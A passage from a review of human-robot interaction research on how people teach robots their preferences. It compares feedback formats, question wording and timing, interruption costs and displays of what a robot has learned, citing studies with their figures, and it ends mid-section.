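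*User Perception of Teachable Robots* (Tarakli and Di Nuovo, 2023) also compared ratings with choices, but its participants watched videos instead of teaching a robot themselves. The videos showed 138 people aged 18 to 26 how Vector, a small wheeled robot, learned to cross a maze, move a cube or sort objects. In some videos, an experimenter used a game controller to give positive and negative feedback. In others, she chose between pairs of recorded motions on a web page. In a third set, the robot downloaded a ready-made program. Each person saw one method and one task, and the researchers staged the robot's behaviour so that it ended up equally skilled with every method.

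People's ratings of ease did not differ significantly between feedback and choices. According to the paper's abstract, people perceived both as easier to use than the download, but neither difference met the researchers' threshold for significance, which they had adjusted for multiple comparisons. The published averages and standard deviations for ease are also nearly identical to those for how responsive the robot seemed, which suggests a copying error.

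Even so, the direction of the result is odd, because a download requires nothing of the user and should have been rated the easiest method by a wide margin. Tarakli and Di Nuovo suggest that teaching by feedback felt easy because it resembles how people teach each other. Alternatively, people who had only watched a video may have been unable to judge effort, and based their ratings on how natural or appealing the method looked. The participants in Koppol's study did the work themselves, so their ratings are better evidence of how much effort each format takes.

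Results also varied by task and viewer. People felt the robot was under more control when it sorted objects than when it crossed the maze. Those who scored higher on a personality scale for intellect tended to find choosing easier (correlation of 0.42). The researchers examined many such correlations, so some may be due to chance.

### Offering several formats at once

A designer does not have to pick a single format. Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, asked 33 people to teach a real robot arm to play minigolf. All of them watched 40 pairs of swings and said whether they liked the first, the second, both or neither. For 15 people, that was the only option. The other 18 could also:

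- mark a swing as a guide for later ones;
- mark a swing as one to avoid;
- move a slider to make the robot's swings more or less varied;
- move a slider to change the speed;
- save a swing and return to it later;
- take hold of the arm and demonstrate.

| | Choices only | Choices and six extra options |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hits out of 80 swings, median | 5 | 26.5 |
| Swings before the first hit, average | 34.6 | 17.6 |
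| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 4.17 |

The differences in hits and satisfaction were significant, but the difference in time to the first hit was not quite (p = 0.08). Five times as many hits is a large improvement, but the study cannot show whether it came from the combination or from one or two useful controls. For example, the speed slider may have helped on its own, because it directly changed every later swing and a ball hit too gently never reaches the hole.

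People did not always prefer the options linked to success. They ranked guidance highest overall, but its use had no measurable relationship with hits. They ranked the variation slider lowest and often called it useless, although lower variation and higher speed were each associated with slightly more hits. These links are weak, and the direction of cause is unclear, because a sensible user turns variation down after the robot starts succeeding.

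Only two people completed a demonstration, even though it could have saved them many rounds of choosing. Beierling and colleagues suggest that people did not see its value, found it too much effort or felt intimidated by the robot.

The speed slider scored about 80 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale and the variation slider about 69. The other three options that people used regularly scored in between. But people rated each option separately, and the study did not use the NASA-TLX. So it doesn't show how demanding it was to have all the options on one screen, which is the main worry about combining them. The researchers recommend measuring this in future.

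### Adding feedback the user gives anyway

Another option is to combine explicit and implicit feedback. In the study by Candon and colleagues, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The person can press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action. The robot can also learn from what the person does with the ingredients. Someone who puts the cheese on before the sauce probably wants the robot to pass the cheese first.

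The method, called PIE, applies the choice model to both the person's actions and their button presses. It treats each action as a choice from everything the person could have done at that moment, and each button press as a judgement of the robot's action against its alternatives. Both depend on the same weights, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. PIE has eight weights, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many may be on the worktop at once.

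The researchers tested PIE on simulated people who made ten pizzas each and on 21 real people who made three.

| Source of feedback | Error in weights, simulated people | Error in weights, real people | Conflict percentage, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36.4% |

In simulation, using both sources was significantly better than using either alone. With real people, the effect of the source on the error in the weights was only a trend (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not directly compare the three averages. The best source also depended on the measure of clarity. Both sources together gave the smallest error in the weights, but the person's actions alone led to the fewest wrong robot actions. With so few people, that difference may well be noise.

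The buttons did poorly on their own, which may be the more useful result. Simulated people gave correct feedback after every robot action, but real people pressed the buttons only when they chose to, despite occasional reminders. A robot that watches what people do gets evidence throughout the task.

The researchers calculated all three sets of results afterwards from the same recordings. The robot did not adapt during the session, and everyone could use the buttons, so the study could not test whether people would need to press them less often if the robot also learned from their actions.

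### Do the studies agree?

The table sets these studies beside the cup-and-ball experiment by Hindemith and colleagues, which compared star ratings with choices.

| Study | Which was easier for users? | Which taught the robot more? |
|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | Demonstrating and thumbs up or down | Not measured |
| Tarakli and Di Nuovo | No significant difference between feedback and choices | Not measured |
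| Shankar and colleagues | Questionnaire by time, comments by mental and physical demand | Not compared |
| Hindemith and colleagues | No significant difference between stars and choices | Choices |
| Beierling and colleagues | Workload not measured; more satisfaction with extra options | Choices with extra options |
| Candon and colleagues | Not compared | Unclear with real people |

No format is best for both ease and learning, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the two are considered separately. Koppol's participants found thumbs up or down easier than comparing landings, while Hindemith's robot learned more from choices than from star ratings. Both can be true, because a quick judgement of one motion may be less reliable.

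The results for demonstrations conflict more directly. Koppol's participants liked demonstrating a landing, but hardly anyone in the minigolf study was willing to demonstrate a swing. Flying a spacecraft with a keyboard is very different from taking hold of a robot's arm. Koppol's participants also had to try every format, whereas the minigolf players could stick to clicking hearts. People may avoid a format they would have found easy.

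Shankar's participants with paralysis found giving comments less demanding on average than selecting levels, and the young adults without mobility limitations in the study by Madan and colleagues preferred describing discomfort to stating a force. Both groups were small, but similar results from such different people make it more likely that words suit people who know what bothers them but not which setting would fix it.

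A format's name tells readers little about how hard it is to use. In a "comparison" format, a user may answer either 15 questions that the robot chose for their clarity, as in the study by Bıyık and colleagues, or 153 that it did not choose, so the results for one cannot be applied to the other.

### How strong the evidence is

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback, selected from 199 screened records from 2020 to 2025. Each study had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the robot and the people.

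The review cites ten of the 20 studies as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger. The larger studies' participants were not representative of the robots' intended users. The review's own virtual-reality experiment has the same weakness, since its 44 participants came from the researchers' institute.

Small studies can miss real differences. If 20 people each try two interfaces, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation of the individual differences. Many studies of feedback report that two methods "did not differ significantly" in ease, but in groups of this size, that is weak evidence that the methods are equally easy.

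Coroiu and colleagues also counted what the studies measured. Satisfaction and mental workload appeared in five studies each. Trust and perceived safety appeared in one each, although many of these robots work within reach of people. The most common measure of the feedback itself was how much people gave, which eight studies recorded, while only two checked whether the feedback was correct.

The 179 studies that did not qualify were not necessarily bad. The review searched a single database, used search terms that may have missed relevant work, and excluded studies that measured only the robot or only the person. Leaving out the robot-only studies probably makes the field look more attentive to users than it is.

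Researchers use simulated users because their preference weights are known and they can answer thousands of questions without tiring. But simulated users usually answer according to the same choice model that the robot uses to interpret their answers. For example, Merker and colleagues simulated a person who ignores every other feature when the robot names one to focus on. A real person may be unable to ignore some of those features, such as whether a cup is about to spill.

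Such simulations can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and can test what happens when one fails. For example, when Candon and colleagues gave the robot the wrong β for people's actions, its error increased significantly. But simulations cannot reveal human behaviour that nobody thought to program. PIE's error was 0.15 with simulated people and 0.849 with real ones, although part of that gap must be due to the real people making seven fewer pizzas.

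**Assigned preferences.** To calculate the error in the learned weights, researchers need to know the correct weights, so they often assign participants a preference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee after researchers told them its four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. Candon's participants could choose a preference, but only from a prepared list, and the experimenter went through examples with them to make sure they understood it.

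Assigning participants a preference to teach spares them from working out what they want, which is one of the hardest parts of giving feedback. It also rules out wishes that the robot has no feature to represent, unless the researchers deliberately include one. But participants have to remember someone else's preference and may not care about it, so they may make mistakes that they would not make at home. A study could avoid these problems by letting people teach their own preferences and then asking them to choose between the learned motion and others without knowing which is which. The researchers could not then measure the exact error in the learned weights, but they would be testing the result that users care about.

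The study sessions were short. Koppol's participants answered five questions in each format, and Candon's sessions lasted about 45 minutes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* found low workload overall, perhaps because participants had no time pressure and nobody told them how well they were doing. The researchers say they would need more strenuous conditions to detect any differences between their methods. Someone cooking dinner has far less attention to spare for a robot's questions about shelf heights than these participants did.

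Fatigue also builds up during a session. The exhausted participant in Shankar's study rated comments as more tiring because of the comparisons that came before, so the order in which people try two methods can affect the methods' scores. A user at home might give feedback every day for weeks, and could get quicker with practice or give up on an interface that seemed easy for five questions.

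## How wording, timing and format change the answer

A user whose preferences haven't changed can still give different feedback about the same motion if the robot words its question differently, asks at another moment or asks for another kind of answer. A robot that ignores this will mistake the effects of its interface for the user's preferences.

### Two ways to judge an unfinished motion

Some interfaces save the user's time by showing short clips of the robot and asking "Which is better?" The question is ambiguous when the clips stop before the task is finished, because the user may judge either what has happened so far or whether the robot is going about the task sensibly.

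Two quantities capture these two judgements. Partial return is the total reward the robot collects during the clip. Regret is how much the robot's decisions in the clip cost it, compared with the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results:

regret = best total possible from the start − (partial return + best total still possible from the end of the clip)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies the difference in a simple game in which a van makes a delivery. In a simplified version, the van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching the destination. Suppose each clip shows three moves and the van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 44.

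| Clip | Partial return | Best total still possible afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the destination, collecting two coins | −1 | 41 | 4 |
| Straight towards the destination | −3 | 47 | 0 |

Two people who both want the highest final score can prefer different vans. Someone who counts the points so far prefers the van that collected the coins, while someone who judges each van's decisions prefers the one that headed for the destination.

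The choice model works with either quantity, but most methods assume partial return. Suppose the user judges by regret and picks the van heading for the destination. A robot that assumes partial return will conclude that the user dislikes coins, because coins are the only difference it counts between the clips. A robot that assumes regret will correctly conclude only that a coin is worth less than 3 points.

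The same confusion can arise in the coffee example. Before either path reaches the laptop, the detour only looks slow. A cautious user who judges the motion so far prefers the straight path, while an equally cautious user who considers where the arm is heading prefers the detour.

Showing complete motions avoids the problem. If two motions start from the same place, run to the end of the task and have predictable results, partial return and regret always rank them in the same order. However, the user has to watch for longer.

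### Numbers, training and new wording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether an interface can steer people towards one way of judging. They taught all participants the rules of the game, so that everyone had the same goal, and then randomly assigned them to different versions of the interface.

In the display experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and 42 saw no numbers. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. In the training experiment, with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs of clips before the real comparisons began. In a follow-up, new participants received the same training, then judged a different game about a spaceship.

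Another experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how many of people's choices matched each quantity, first without the steering and then with it.

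| Change to the interface | Choices that matched partial return | Choices that matched regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers and training people both had significant effects in the original game. A real interface can't show the correct numbers, because it would already need to know the user's reward function. The effect of training is also partly due to wording, because trained people then had to say which path had "the highest score so far" or the best possible final score, while the control group answered the neutral question.

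Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. The researchers suggest that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. These participants found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return, but they rated that difficulty only 2.4 out of 7. They also felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught, so the calculation may have been the main obstacle. Training also had less room to help, because people's choices already matched regret fairly well without it.

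Rewording the question significantly moved choices towards partial return but not towards regret. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place and tried two reworded questions, but neither significantly moved choices towards its target. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up as well as the points it had earned, but it moved their choices towards regret instead. The researchers had picked the wordings for the original game by voting among themselves. These mixed results suggest that designers should test a question on users before relying on it.

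The wording experiment was also small and selective. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing checks of understanding or attention, so the results describe people who understood the game well. A hurried user at home may respond differently.

In most of the comparisons, reward functions learned from the steered answers also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's answers. Training people in partial return was an exception in the original game. Their answers fitted the algorithm's assumption much better, but the algorithm learned less from them. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, because several reward functions can fit the same partial-return answers equally well.

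### Does the interface shape the answer or hear it?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training users to fit the robot's algorithm changes only how they turn their wishes into a choice between clips, not the wishes themselves. In the van game, for example, a participant wants the highest final score whichever way they compare the clips. The researchers are responding to the concern that such training may seem backwards, since an adaptive robot is supposed to fit its user.

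That is a reasonable aim, but the researchers assigned the goal, so the experiments could not test whether it holds for people's own wishes. Someone at home may not have decided how close to the laptop is too close, and the question could then influence their decision.

Training can also lead people to give answers they don't believe. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). In the original game, people trained in regret averaged 6.3, while those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. A user who has learned to judge only what happens in the clip may choose the arm heading straight for the laptop while thinking it is making a mistake.

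Avoiding all influence isn't possible either. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each user to decide how to judge the paths, and the robot then has to infer how they did it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A question with a clear meaning makes the answer easier to interpret, provided the robot's interpretation matches what the user was asked. The user also needs some way to object if the resulting behaviour is wrong.

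Displaying numbers would be riskier in a home, where the robot could show only its own estimate of how well each motion suits the user. If people follow the numbers as readily as these participants did, they may confirm the robot's estimate even when it is wrong.

A robot could also ask both kinds of question on purpose. In the researchers' example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying a ticket is a poor decision. Similarly, a user could say that they like getting the coffee quickly but that the robot was wrong to take the risk. The robot would learn more from both answers than from either alone, as long as it recorded which question each one answered.

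### Prompted and unprompted feedback

The timing of a question can change the answer even if the wording stays the same. Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment in which 44 people sorted coloured objects in a workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates. The robot's path crossed those of two other robots. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down.

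For 21 people, the question appeared after every three crates the robot took to a conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it by pressing a controller button whenever they wanted to comment.

| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |

Prompts drew more feedback, and the researchers found no credible difference in workload or in the time spent on each response. They conclude that the extra feedback required no additional effort from people. The evidence for that is weak, because the range of plausible differences in workload was wide.

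Unprompted feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt. Everyone rated their perceived safety in a questionnaire after the session, and the share of thumbs up tracked these ratings much more closely among people who chose when to give feedback than among those who were prompted. There was also weak evidence that unprompted feedback was more sensitive to how close the robot had come to hitting the participant.

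There were more prompted responses, but they may not have contained more information in total. An answer that is "yes" 93% of the time carries at most about 0.37 bits, compared with 0.76 bits for one that is "yes" 78% of the time. By this rough calculation, nine prompted responses carry at most 3.4 bits and five unprompted ones at most 4.0.

The experiment may understate how well prompts can work, because of their timing and wording. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been pleased with it. The question may also have encouraged people to answer yes, because the robot stopped automatically whenever it came within a metre of anyone. A participant could feel uneasy and still think the distance had been "sufficient". Asking "Did the robot come too close for comfort?" might have drawn more criticism.

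The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback. If these people were in the unprompted group, leaving them out hides a serious weakness of the method, because a robot that waits for comments learns nothing from a user who makes none.

### When the user doesn't know what to say

People often can't tell what a robot still needs to learn, though they can usually tell when it has come too close. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 18 people who tidied household objects while wearing smart glasses. The glasses shared the wearer's view with a robot, which had to learn facts and preferences such as who owned a cup, what they drank from it and where it belonged.

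Each person tidied three sets of five objects. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in the third, it asked while they were handling the objects. In both questioning rounds, the robot used the same method to choose what to ask about and asked at most three questions per object.

| | User decides what to say | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
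|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Burden of working out what the robot lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Feeling of interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload was almost identical, but it came from different sources. When the robot asked the questions, people felt significantly less need to keep track of what it didn't know. One participant had struggled to decide "what kind of knowledge it needs". Waiting until the end to ask significantly increased people's need to recall what they had been doing with each object. Answers to two related questions, about identifying the right object and giving accurate information, did not differ significantly between asking during the task and asking after it.

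Questions during the task felt the most disruptive on average. The overall test of interruption was not significant, although a direct comparison with questions afterwards was just significant (p = 0.046). Most people still preferred being asked during the task. The study did not test how well the robot could use the answers, so it shows how timing changes the burden on users but not which method teaches the robot more.

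Together, the two experiments suggest that both the user and the robot should be able to start feedback. A user should be able to complain about the coffee's path at any moment, because they will notice a problem before the robot does. The robot should ask about things the user would not think to mention, such as whether they mind guests drinking from their favourite mug.

### What an interruption costs

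Terashima and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments on interruptions. In one, Bailey and colleagues had a computer interrupt people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Mid-task interruptions significantly increased people's completion times, errors, discomfort and anxiety. In the other, Mannem and colleagues had a robot ask its human teammates questions. The timing and content of the questions and the robot's distance from the person all affected performance, and people rated robots that interrupted them as less usable.

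A robot can weigh this cost against the information it expects to gain, as in Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row.

Suppose a robot asks a question only when the question is worth at least a certain number of bits, and this threshold falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 bits over the minute after its last question. The robot would wait about 35 seconds to ask a question worth 0.47 bits, like the choice between fast-and-near and slow-and-far. It would wait about 53 seconds to ask one worth 0.21 bits, and would never ask one worth only 0.05 bits.

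This rule spaces questions out based on the time since the last one, but it doesn't account for what the user is doing now. The robot could still speak while the user is pouring boiling water. A better penalty for asking would also rise during delicate work and fall at natural breaks.

However, the most convenient moment may not produce the most informative answer. Coroiu and colleagues' prompts arrived at a natural break in the robot's work and drew almost nothing but praise. Hu and colleagues' participants had to think back when the robot waited until the end. As a compromise, the robot could save a short recording of the moment it is unsure about and show it at the next break, so that the user doesn't have to rely on memory.

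### Questions people find good

Cakmak (2010) reports in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that people found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions than when it learned passively. But people don't enjoy a constant stream of questions, and they sometimes ignore a question they think is bad.

To find out what makes a question good, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three types:

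- A label question asks the user to judge a motion, as in "Can I pour cereal like this?"
- A demonstration question asks the user to show the robot what to do from a particular starting position.
- A feature question asks about one aspect of the task, such as "Can I pour at different heights?"

One study first looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four simple tabletop tasks and could question the experimenter before and while trying the tasks. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% asked for a judgement and 4% asked for a demonstration. Most questions needed only a yes or no, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement to show what they meant.

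In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions about that skill.

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who found it the smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who found it the easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time Simon took to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
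| Average time people took to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

People ranked feature questions significantly higher for smartness, but the differences in ease were not significant. Some people had trouble understanding them, and the experimenter had to repeat the question. Excluding those cases, feature questions took 4.1 seconds to answer on average, close to the time for a label question.

The comparison is flawed because each type of question was always paired with the same skill. People may have found the question about cereal easy partly because the pouring motion was obviously wrong. Simon's questions were also scripted, so the experiment shows how people react to good feature questions but not whether a robot can come up with them. Cakmak and Thomaz consider feature questions the hardest type to generate automatically in a form people understand.

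Simon used its body to help with that last problem. A technical question about the gripper's angle would baffle most people, but Simon could tilt the bottle and ask whether to keep it that way. A robot carrying coffee could likewise raise and lower the cup while asking whether height matters.

Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but a yes or no can leave out something the user knows. One participant said yes to Simon and later explained in the questionnaire that the answer was right only for a full box of cereal. Another found that the right answer to a feature question depended on the circumstances. The researchers suggest that robots should be able to interpret "sometimes" and "possibly". In the coffee example, a robot that hears "sometimes" could ask whether the answer changes when the laptop is closed.

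### Letting the robot choose the format

The robot can also choose the format of its question to suit what it needs to know. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, call this adaptive feedback selection. Their robot already knows its main task but not what damage it should avoid on the way. In one test, it has to cross a room without breaking vases, and breaking one on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet. It learns in a loop:

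1. It groups situations with similar features, such as those with a vase on a carpet.
2. It selects some situations from every group, taking more from groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions.
3. It picks the format with the best score and uses it to ask about all the selected situations.
4. It updates its predictions and starts again, until it has used up its budget for questions.

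The formats include approving an action, correcting it, choosing the safer of two actions and demonstrating a safe one. In some versions, the user also says how serious the damage would be. As the researchers describe the method, the score works like this:

score = (chance of getting an answer × information gain) ÷ cost + bonus for formats the robot has rarely used

The paper's equation divides by information gain instead, which contradicts its text and would favour the least informative format. The bonus makes the robot try each format occasionally, because it can only find out how much it learns from a format by using it.

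Suppose the robot wants to know how to carry coffee past the laptop. It can ask for a spoken yes or no, which takes 4 seconds and provides 0.4 bits, or for a push on its arm, which takes 8 seconds and provides 1.6 bits. Leaving out the bonus, the scores might be:

| Format | Chance of an answer, hands free | Score | Chance of an answer, hands full | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes or no | 90% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.08 |
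| Push on the arm | 80% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.02 |

The robot should ask for a push when the user's hands are free and a spoken answer when they are full. Anand and Saisubramanian's method can't yet choose between formats on that basis. It gives each format a fixed cost and a fixed chance of an answer, so only the information gain changes as the robot learns. The researchers say the method could account for the user's situation, but that accurate probabilities for each situation would be hard to obtain.

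In four simulated tasks, their method caused no more damage than the alternatives, which included always choosing the format that took the least user effort and always choosing the one the user was most likely to answer. When the robot could use only one format, corrections worked best, but they require the user to watch it constantly. The best order for combining formats depended on the task. The robot did better with demonstrations before corrections in a box-pushing task, but with corrections first in the vase task. A designer would struggle to choose a good order in advance, which is a strong argument for letting the robot adapt.

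All the users were simulated, and they always responded immediately and accurately when they gave an answer. Real users might find frequent changes of format confusing, since they would have to work out again what the robot is asking for each time. The formula does not account for that effort.

Researchers also have no standard measure of the burden on the teacher that works for every feedback format, as Cui, Koppol and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*. Even time depends on what the designer counts. Simon's label questions were faster than its feature questions when counting only the time people took to answer (3.3 seconds against 7.2), but slower when the time Simon took to ask was included (17.4 seconds against 16.7).

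## Showing the user what the robot has learned

A user who can't see what the robot has learned may keep pushing the cup away from the laptop and never mention that the arm carries it too high. The robot can calculate that more feedback about the laptop would teach it almost nothing, but the user doesn't see this.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its user thinks it has learned. In one example, a person teaching an autonomous car to drive on highways gives it a random mix of overtaking, lane changes and merging. If the car could show that it was least certain about merging, the teacher could concentrate on that and would have a better idea of when to stop teaching.

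### A glance at the expected answer

The least disruptive display may be the robot's own head. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had a robot predict where the user was about to put an object and look there. To make the prediction, the robot averages the choice model over its belief and picks the most probable action. It turns its head faster when it is more confident:

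speed of the glance = top speed × predicted probability of the action

Suppose the robot in the coffee example thinks the user is cautious with probability 0.88, and β = 1. It predicts that the user would steer the cup along the slow-and-far path with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79, so it looks toward that path at 79% of top speed. A hurried user would see at once that the robot has misjudged them. But even if the robot were certain that the user was cautious, it would reach only 88% of top speed, because it allows for the user's mistakes.

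The researchers first tested the predictions without gaze, in an online study where 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. In the version with feedback, the character moved towards the bin it expected to be correct before the object went into the right one.

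| What the character started with | Effect of showing its guesses |
|---|---|
| No bias towards any rule | People judged its knowledge more accurately, but it learned no better |
| A strong bias towards the nearest bin | People gave more outer-ring examples, and it learned better |
| No feature for shape, so it could not learn the outer-ring rule | People gave more examples, especially from the outer ring, and judged its knowledge of that rule more accurately, but it performed worse |

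Everyone taught without the guesses first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In the last case, people kept teaching the outer-ring rule until they realised the character could not learn it. This took extra effort but gave them a better idea of what the character could do.

Seventeen students then taught a real PR2 robot that started with the bias towards the nearest bin. The researchers didn't explain the robot's gaze, and only nine students realised that it showed what the robot expected. The others thought the robot was nodding or watching where the object came from. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the glance varied. When the robot used gaze, the nine gave more outer-ring examples and the robot learned better. The other eight showed neither effect. The nine may simply have been more attentive teachers. Still, a designer could avoid much of the confusion by telling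 users what the glance means.

### Sample motions

A glance shows one prediction at a time. The robot can show more of what it has learned by playing back several motions, although the user then has to stop teaching and watch. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, chose the motions in three steps:

1. After every five demonstrations, the robot estimates a reward function and works out the best action in each position.
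2. It simulates motions from starting positions all over the map and sorts them into successes and failures. A success is any motion that ends at a goal the user has demonstrated.
3. It shows the user five motions with the same proportion of failures as the full set, rounding the number of failures up.

If the robot fails from 30% of starting positions, 1.5 of the five motions should be failures, so it shows two. If it fails from only 3%, it still shows one. Showing one failure in five makes a nearly finished robot look worse than it is, but it lets the user see a rare failure.

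Twenty-six people taught a simulated robot on a laptop to reach either of two goals. One group saw sample motions after every batch of demonstrations, and the other saw them only at the end. Everyone saw the percentage of starting positions from which the robot succeeded. The researchers tested people's understanding by asking them to predict what the robot would do.

| Correct predictions out of 5 | Motions shown throughout | Motions shown only at the end |
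|---|---|---|
| Next step, after the first batch | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next step, after the last batch | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Final goal, after the first batch | 3.30 | 1.90 |
| Final goal, after the last batch | 4.80 | 3.90 |

All four differences were significant, although six people's predictions of the final goal were excluded because of a data error. Everyone who saw the motions throughout trained the robot to succeed from every starting position, and they needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Four people in the other group had not managed this even after ten batches. Participants' comments suggest this was because the sample motions showed people which side of the map needed teaching, while some people who saw only the percentage kept refining one route or gave up when the number stopped rising.

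The two groups did not differ significantly in mental demand or in how well they felt they understood the robot. Each person tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

The method's definition of success would be a problem for a robot that has to learn preferences, because a motion counts as a success even if it reaches the goal the user wanted less. Like a progress rating, success also doesn't depend on how the robot got there. To show what it had learned about the user's preferences, the robot would need to pick motions that reveal how it trades one feature against another.

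*Robots That Know What to Ask* points out that even well-chosen motions leave the user to work out what is wrong. If the arm takes an odd path, the user may not know whether the robot has learned the wrong thing about the laptop, the table or the people nearby. The paper instead proposes naming the features on which the robot needs more teaching.

### A screen, or a headset and a wristband

A separate display can show the robot's plan and its uncertainty while the robot is moving. Habibian and colleagues tested two such displays with 12 people, who taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a wooden chair into its base. When the arm headed for the wrong place, participants could stop it and guide it to the right one.

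The robot trained several neural networks on the same corrections, each from different random starting values. It used the average of their predictions as its next position and treated a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty. For example, if five networks predict that the arm should carry a cup at heights of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 centimetres, the robot plans for 20 with low uncertainty. It also plans for 20 if they predict 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35, but with high uncertainty.

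Each participant taught the robot in three ways:

- With no display, they had only the robot's movements to go on.
- With a screen, they saw a simulated arm and coloured spheres that marked the positions the robot had learned, green where it was confident and red where it was uncertain.
- With an augmented-reality headset, they saw the positions overlaid on the real workspace. An inflatable wristband squeezed their wrist when the arm approached a position the robot was uncertain about.

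With no display, people misread what the robot was trying to do 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was reaching for the leftmost chair leg, but the user corrected it towards the rightmost, so the robot learned the wrong response. With either display, the screen or the headset and wristband, every correction matched the step the robot was attempting. The robot's positions were significantly more accurate with the screen than with no display, and more accurate still with the headset and wristband.

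People rated both the screen and the headset with wristband as significantly clearer about what the robot had learned, and easier to interpret, than watching the robot alone. The screen also significantly increased their trust, while the increase with the headset and wristband was not significant. Some disliked looking away from the robot to check the screen, but several still preferred it because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable.

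The study can't show whether the headset or the wristband caused the extra accuracy, because people always used them together. A wristband can convey very little, but the user can feel it while watching the arm. It would suit a simple warning such as "I'm unsure about this part", and a screen could show the details.

People may not need to wear a headset for long. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, used augmented reality to improve how 20 novices gave demonstrations. In simulation, they had found that a robot could learn much better from some successful demonstrations than from others. Variation in path, timing or the angle of contact reduced the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. They used such results to create visual guidance for the novices.

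The benefit lasted after the guidance was removed. Two months later, with no refresher, robots taught by the trained participants had success rates 24 percentage points higher on a new obstacle-avoidance task and 39 points higher on average with unfamiliar fruits. The guidance taught people how to demonstrate well in general, while a display of the robot's current belief goes out of date with every answer. A user might accept wearing a headset for a few lessons if the skill lasts.

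### How much detail to show

A robot can show the user either just its best guess or its whole belief about what they want. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 25 people. The robot inferred a momentary goal rather than learning lasting preferences. As the user steered the arm with a joystick, the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped steer towards it, taking more control as its confidence grew.

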